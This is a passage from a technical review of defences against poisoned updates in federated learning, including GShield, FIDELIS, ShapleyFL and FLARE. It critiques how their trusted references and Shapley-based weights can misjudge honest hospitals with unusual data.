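The GShield experiments divided the data among 50 clients with a Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 0.5$), and half of the clients took part in each round. Malicious clients flipped labels and appeared only after the safe rounds, so the experimental design guaranteed the clean start that GShield assumes. With five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, the model trained with GShield recognised 76.8% of the attacked class on the network-traffic dataset CIC-Darknet2020, while the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME all stayed below 0.3%. On Fashion-MNIST it recognised 92.3%, compared with 88.8% for the best of the other methods. The results show that the filter protects the model, but they include no false-alarm rate for honest clients.

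More safe rounds did not reliably help. With 25% malicious clients, going from 5 to 15 safe rounds lowered recall for the attacked class from 76.8% to 62.3% on CIC-Darknet2020 and from 97.9% to 88.4% on a handwritten-digit dataset, but raised it from 83.7% to 91.2% on a second network dataset.

For the reference to be valid, the early rounds must contain no attackers, or so few that they fall into the discarded cluster. They must also include every kind of honest client. If the server picks half of the clients at random each round, each client has a 3% chance of missing all of the first five rounds, so one or two out of 50 will typically be missing from the reference.

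Early updates must also resemble later ones, which is harder to ensure. Each honest gradient can be split into a shared part, which points towards a better model for everyone, and an individual part, which reflects the client's own data. If the shared part has length 10 and the individual parts have length 3 and are at right angles to it and to one another, the cosine between two clients is $100/109 = 0.92$. Later the shared part shrinks because the model has learned most of what the clients agree on. When its length is 2, the cosine between the two clients is $4/13 = 0.31$, and a range learned in the first rounds would reject both. The model kept its accuracy in the GShield tests, so this did not happen often enough to ruin training, but the paper does not track the similarities of honest clients over time.

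### A judge trained on public data

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a trusted server nor trusted clients. The clients coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter, and each client trains its own judge model using the same public dataset. To build the judge, a client trains the shared starting model on the public data and records nine statistics about the gradients in each batch, such as the mean, range and skew. It condenses these into 45 numbers and repeats the process many times. The judge is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are easy to separate as anomalies.

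The clients then test every judge on a held-out part of the public data and vote for those that classify it as benign. The judge with the most votes is used to select which updates enter the average. Because the public data is clean, the vote tests for false alarms but not for the ability to detect poisoning. A malicious client could submit a judge that accepts everything, and it would pass the test with no false alarms.

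Carney and colleagues trained the judge on photos from a public collection of cat and dog breeds, and gave the clients cat and dog photos from a different collection. A quarter of the clients were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. The judge caught 95–100% of these clients in most rounds, but its F1-score was only about 70–75%, with a maximum of 90%.

The false-alarm rate follows from these two figures if they refer to the same rounds. If the judge catches every attacker and has an F1-score between 0.70 and 0.75, only 54% to 60% of the clients it flags are malicious. With 100 clients, 25 of them attackers, it would flag 17 to 21 of the 75 honest ones, or 22% to 29%.

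Every client had 400 cat photos and 400 dog photos, so unequal class mixes cannot explain these errors. One possible cause is that the judge learned normal behaviour from one photo collection and then assessed models trained on another. A client with mostly cat photos would probably differ even more from what the judge learned as normal. The problem does not show in the shared model's accuracy, which stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious.

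Carney and colleagues object to an earlier blockchain design because its public dataset may be poisoned or unrepresentative of the task. The same objection applies to FIDELIS, where every judge learns from one public dataset, so the clients' vote cannot correct a fault in it.

### What the operator has to trust

The table lists what each reference takes for granted and which honest clients it is likely to misjudge.

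| Reference | Method | What must be trusted | Honest clients it misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's own clean examples | FLTrust | The examples are clean and cover the clients' kinds of data | Those whose updates point away from the server's |
| Validation set | RONI, Shapley value, leave-one-out score | The labels are correct and rare cases are present | Those whose data the set lacks, such as Mavericks |
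| Client's previous update | KeTS | The client was honest at first, and attackers behave erratically | Those with noisy updates, or whose data or labels change |
| One safe client and others like it | Model Consistency-Based Defense | The first client is honest and typical | Those unlike the first client, or with very repetitive data |
| First rounds of training | GShield | Early rounds have few or no attackers, include all kinds of clients and resemble later rounds | Those outside the densest cluster, and possibly many more late in training |
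| Public dataset | FIDELIS | The dataset is clean and similar to private data, and most clients are honest | Those whose data differ from the public set |

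## ShapleyFL on hospital data: lowering a client's weight instead of accusing it

The server uses each reference in the previous section to decide which clients to trust, and each leads it to misjudge some honest ones. It can avoid that decision by giving each client a weight that rises and falls with its score. *ShapleyFL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, KDD 2023) does this with Shapley values. A client that harms the model loses influence, whether it is an attacker or a hospital with a faulty scanner, without the server having to label it malicious.

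### From Shapley value to weight

In round $t$ the server estimates the Shapley value $\phi_k^t$ of each participating client from the performance of rebuilt models on a validation set. These values shrink as the model improves, so the early rounds would outweigh the late ones. To prevent this, the server scales each round's values between the lowest and the highest:

$$z_k^t = \frac{\phi_k^t - \min_j \phi_j^t}{\max_j \phi_j^t - \min_j \phi_j^t}.$$

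The lowest-scoring client gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The server then updates a running score, $s_k^t = \beta\, s_k^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, z_k^t$, with $\beta = 0.3$, so the latest round makes up 70% of it, as in Otmani and colleagues' FedSV. A client that sits out a round keeps its old score. Each client's weight in the average is its running score divided by the sum of all clients' running scores, regardless of dataset size.

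The table applies this to the five honest clients from the earlier FedSV example, assuming they get the same Shapley values in every round.

| Client | Shapley value | Share of the total Shapley value | Scaled score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 15% | 0.33 | 10% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.05 each | 25% each | 1 | 30% each |

FedSV with $\lambda = 0$ would list clients 1 and 2 as malicious. ShapleyFL labels no client malicious, but it gives client 1 no influence on the model even though its contribution was positive. Client 1 would still get a weight of zero if it had scored 0.0499 and all the others 0.05, because the size of the gap makes no difference.

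This does little harm when clients are interchangeable, because a different client gets the zero from round to round. A client with a running score of 1 drops to 0.30 after one last place and returns to 0.79 after one first place. But an honest client with unusual data may come last every time, which would cut its score from 1 to 0.027 in three rounds. The rule Kuznetsov and Wang use gives zero weight only to clients whose total over all rounds is negative, so a federation of honest clients can keep everyone.

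### Six sources of skin images

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Fed-ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs from *FLamby* (2022), a collection of medical datasets for federated learning. Fed-ISIC2019 has six clients: three imaging systems at the Medical University of Vienna, a skin-cancer practice in Queensland, and hospitals in Barcelona and New York. They hold between 351 and 9,930 training images each, with 53% of the total at the largest. In each of ten runs, the researchers picked two clients at random to send perturbed gradients in all 25 rounds.

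ShapleyFL reached an average accuracy of 64.24%, calculated as the mean recall over the eight types of lesion. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 25.1% over FedAvg, 13.7% over FedProx, 13.4% over RFA (13.8% in their introduction) and 4.4% over an earlier Shapley method. RFA averages updates by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The earlier Shapley method is called FedSV, but it comes from a 2020 paper and is unrelated to Otmani and colleagues' detector. It is unclear whether the gains are percentage points, which would put FedAvg's accuracy at about 39%, or relative increases, which would put it at about 51%.

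The attack was also milder than its name suggests. The malicious clients multiplied each number $a$ in the gradient by $1+b$, with $b$ drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. This never reverses a sign and leaves the gradient unchanged on average. If every number gets its own $b$, the cosine between the perturbed gradient and the honest one is about $1/\sqrt{1+1/12} = 0.96$. Such noise should hardly damage a model. Either the noise in the code was stronger than the formula implies, or much of the gain came from weighting six very different honest clients better than the other methods did. A run without attackers would settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

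Sun and colleagues assume that the hospitals are honest, and present the perturbed gradients as coming from clients that "just fail and send random gradients". The weighting does not depend on the cause, which makes the method attractive to hospitals that must keep working together.

### When low weights don't help

ShapleyFL did well in most of its other tests, which used 100 clients, ten per round, each holding only one or two classes. When clients on CIFAR-10 mislabelled images from classes outside the task, the version that favours high-scoring clients reached 58.22% after 150 rounds, 8.1% better than FedAvg. But when malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST moved every label to the next class, all the methods did badly, and none got past about 62% accuracy, which is below where the plots for the other four scenarios start. Sun and colleagues explain that the task is easy, so a model with clean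 data does very well and flipped labels do severe damage, even when the attackers' weights are low.

Another possible reason is that the weights were not low enough. The scaling measures each client against the worst one in the round, so one very bad client can make the others look good. In the earlier FedSV example with one attacker at −0.30, three milder attackers at 0.00 and six honest clients at 0.05, the scaled scores are 0, 0.86 and 1. Each mild attacker then gets 10% of the weight and each honest client 11.7%. FedSV has the same problem, and lowering weights gradually does not fix it.

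### What a low weight costs the patients

When a client has zero weight, its training is wasted and the model learns nothing from its patients. *FedDAG* (2025) gives an idea of what that can mean for the same six sources, with a test in which FedAvg trained on five of them and then classified images from the sixth.

| Source left out of training | Accuracy on its images |
|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax system | 92.6% |
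| Vienna, older immersion-fluid system | 76.9% |
| Vienna, modern system | 72.5% |
| Barcelona | 40.6% |
| Queensland | 40.2% |
| New York | 27.8% |

Part of the spread must come from differences in difficulty, since the test gives no accuracy for the same images when their source took part. But a model that is wrong on seven in ten images from New York is no use to patients there, and the average over all six sources, 58.4%, doesn't show this. ShapleyFL's accuracy is also measured on pooled test images. Each hospital could test the final model on its own patients and report the result, to find out whether ShapleyFL's weights harm anyone.

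The validation set gives small hospitals little protection. Sun and colleagues used 930 images, of which only about 18 would come from the smallest source. Their accuracy measure helps clients with rare diseases because it counts every type of lesion equally. Xhemrishi and colleagues report that one type makes up 48.7% of the images in the skin dataset and two others about 1% each. A validation set of 930 therefore has around nine images of each rare type, and recognising one more of them raises the average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, about 50 times as much as recognising one more image of the common type. If the Shapley values use the same measure, a hospital whose model recognises a rare disease can get a high score, but chance results on a few images can also decide its weight.

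Huang, Chen and colleagues studied this problem with only honest clients in *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021). Using some approximations, they argue that the Shapley value underrates Mavericks, especially early in training, when Mavericks' updates differ most from other clients' updates. Later, Mavericks' scores approach everyone else's but remain low for the amount of data they hold.

An early low score is especially harmful in the version of ShapleyFL that selects high-scoring clients more often. This version trained faster and more accurately than the one with random selection, but a client's score can recover only when the server selects it. Suppose the average running score is 0.5 and the server picks ten of 100 clients per round. An average client then waits about ten rounds to be selected. A client that starts at 0.5 and comes last drops to 0.15 and waits about 33 rounds. If it comes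 last again, its score drops to 0.045 and it waits about 111 rounds, most of a 150-round run. A Maverick whose value only shows later might not be selected again before training ends.

Huang and colleagues propose selecting clients by comparing their mix of data with the whole federation's, so that Mavericks take part when their classes are most useful to the model. The method assumes that all clients are honest. If the server relies on clients' own descriptions of their data, an attacker could claim to have data on a rare disease.

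A simpler protection is a minimum weight. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule in which half of a client's weight comes from its contribution and half from its share of the data. If contributions cannot be negative, a hospital with 10% of the data always keeps at least 5% of the weight, but so does an attacker with 10%. The rule matched or beat ShapleyFL's accuracy in nearly all of the paper's tests. Over 100 rounds, ShapleyFL with selective sampling took 61,438 seconds, compared with 985 for Ripple Shapley and 481 for training without any scores. But the faster method relies on each client to estimate the immediate value of its own examples and send the result to the server, so a malicious client could report a high value.

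### Using the history of scores

In ShapleyFL, the influence of past rounds fades quickly, which suits the aim of setting the next round's weights. FLContrib, from *History-Aware and Dynamic Client Contribution in Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Basu and colleagues, 2025), adds up each client's Shapley values from all rounds, counting zero for any round the client sits out. Plotting this running total gives a curve for each client, and a sudden bend may show when that client began to poison the model.

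In the test, dishonest clients flipped labels only during one window of rounds. A statistical method then estimated the change points, where each curve changed direction. With one dishonest client among four, flipping labels with 50% probability, the average probability of a change point inside the window was 0.91. It rose to 0.97 when the client flipped labels with 70% probability, and was 0.82 with two dishonest clients among eight. Like KeTS, the method needs the client to behave honestly at first, and an honest hospital that changes its labelling rules would change the direction of its curve too.

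Ghosh and colleagues also cluster the curves to separate honest from dishonest clients. They take all clusters that contain at least one honest client and compare their members with the true set of honest clients. They use the Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined. A value of 1 means that no dishonest client shares a cluster with an honest one. The similarity does not measure false alarms, because an honest client alone in its own cluster does not lower it. It can also be high when the clustering separates no one. If one client is dishonest and all clients end up in one cluster, the similarity is 0.875 with eight clients and 0.75 with four. This may partly explain the finding that separation improves as honest clients join. All clients in these tests had the same kind of data, so the results do not cover honest clients with unusual data.

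Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine weighting with exclusion. Their server gives each client a reputation made up of three parts:

- how closely its update matches the direction of its own past updates
- how far its update lies from the average of the round
- how regularly it takes part and how steady its response times are

The server lets clients above a threshold take part fully, reduces the weight of those between half the threshold and the threshold, and excludes the rest. The threshold starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls when many clients look suspicious. A client loses 0.15 of reputation for a suspicious round and regains 0.05 for a good one, so it needs three good rounds to make up for a suspicious one.

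FLARE provides the best evidence that partial weights are better than a strict cut. When 30% of the clients sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.1% with the full method and 76.7% without partial weights. On average, removing partial weights lowered accuracy more than removing any other component. But FLARE still has a cut-off, and two of its three measures can count against an honest clinic, one if its data are unusual and the other if its internet connection is poor. Younesi and colleagues list avoiding penalties for "users with rare but valid data" as future work.

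The paper's detection F1-scores appear to measure how well the model classifies images. It reports an F1-score of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 with no attack, when there was no malicious client to detect. Under the ALIE attack, the F1-score of 0.293 equals the model's accuracy of 29.3%. These low scores show that FLARE did not protect the CIFAR-10 model from ALIE.

### Exclusion, payment and blame

Weighting is enough when the operator only wants a better shared model and can tolerate some wrong weights. A wrong weight in one round affects one update, and the client can regain influence later. The operator does not need to know whether a bad update came from an attacker or a broken instrument, as long as the final model also works for the clients that lost influence.

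A hospital whose weight stays near zero for months is effectively excluded. An operator with a clean reference run can check whether the hospital also ranked last when every client was honest. If it did, the validation set or the scaling is probably at fault, and setting a minimum weight or using more varied validation images would be better than removing the hospital.

Paying clients needs more care than weighting them, because a client that receives no money has reason to complain even if the model is good. In the table of five honest clients, client 1 contributed 10% of the total Shapley value but would earn nothing if the operator paid by weight. Paying by raw Shapley value avoids this error, but Geimer and colleagues found that clients' shares can depend heavily on the aggregation rule. Zeng and colleagues note that their method can give two clients with identical datasets different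 values if one joins only in the last rounds, and they warn that wrong valuations can cause financial losses and disputes. The members of a federation would have to agree beforehand whether to pay more for data contributed early. The operator can then use a clean reference to measure how much each client's share varies between honest runs, and so judge how large a difference in pay the scores can justify.

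To blame a client, the operator needs the raw scores from the clean reference run and evidence from outside the training. ShapleyFL's scaled scores can't replace the raw ones, because a hospital that always came last in the clean run already has a scaled score of zero, which cannot fall further.
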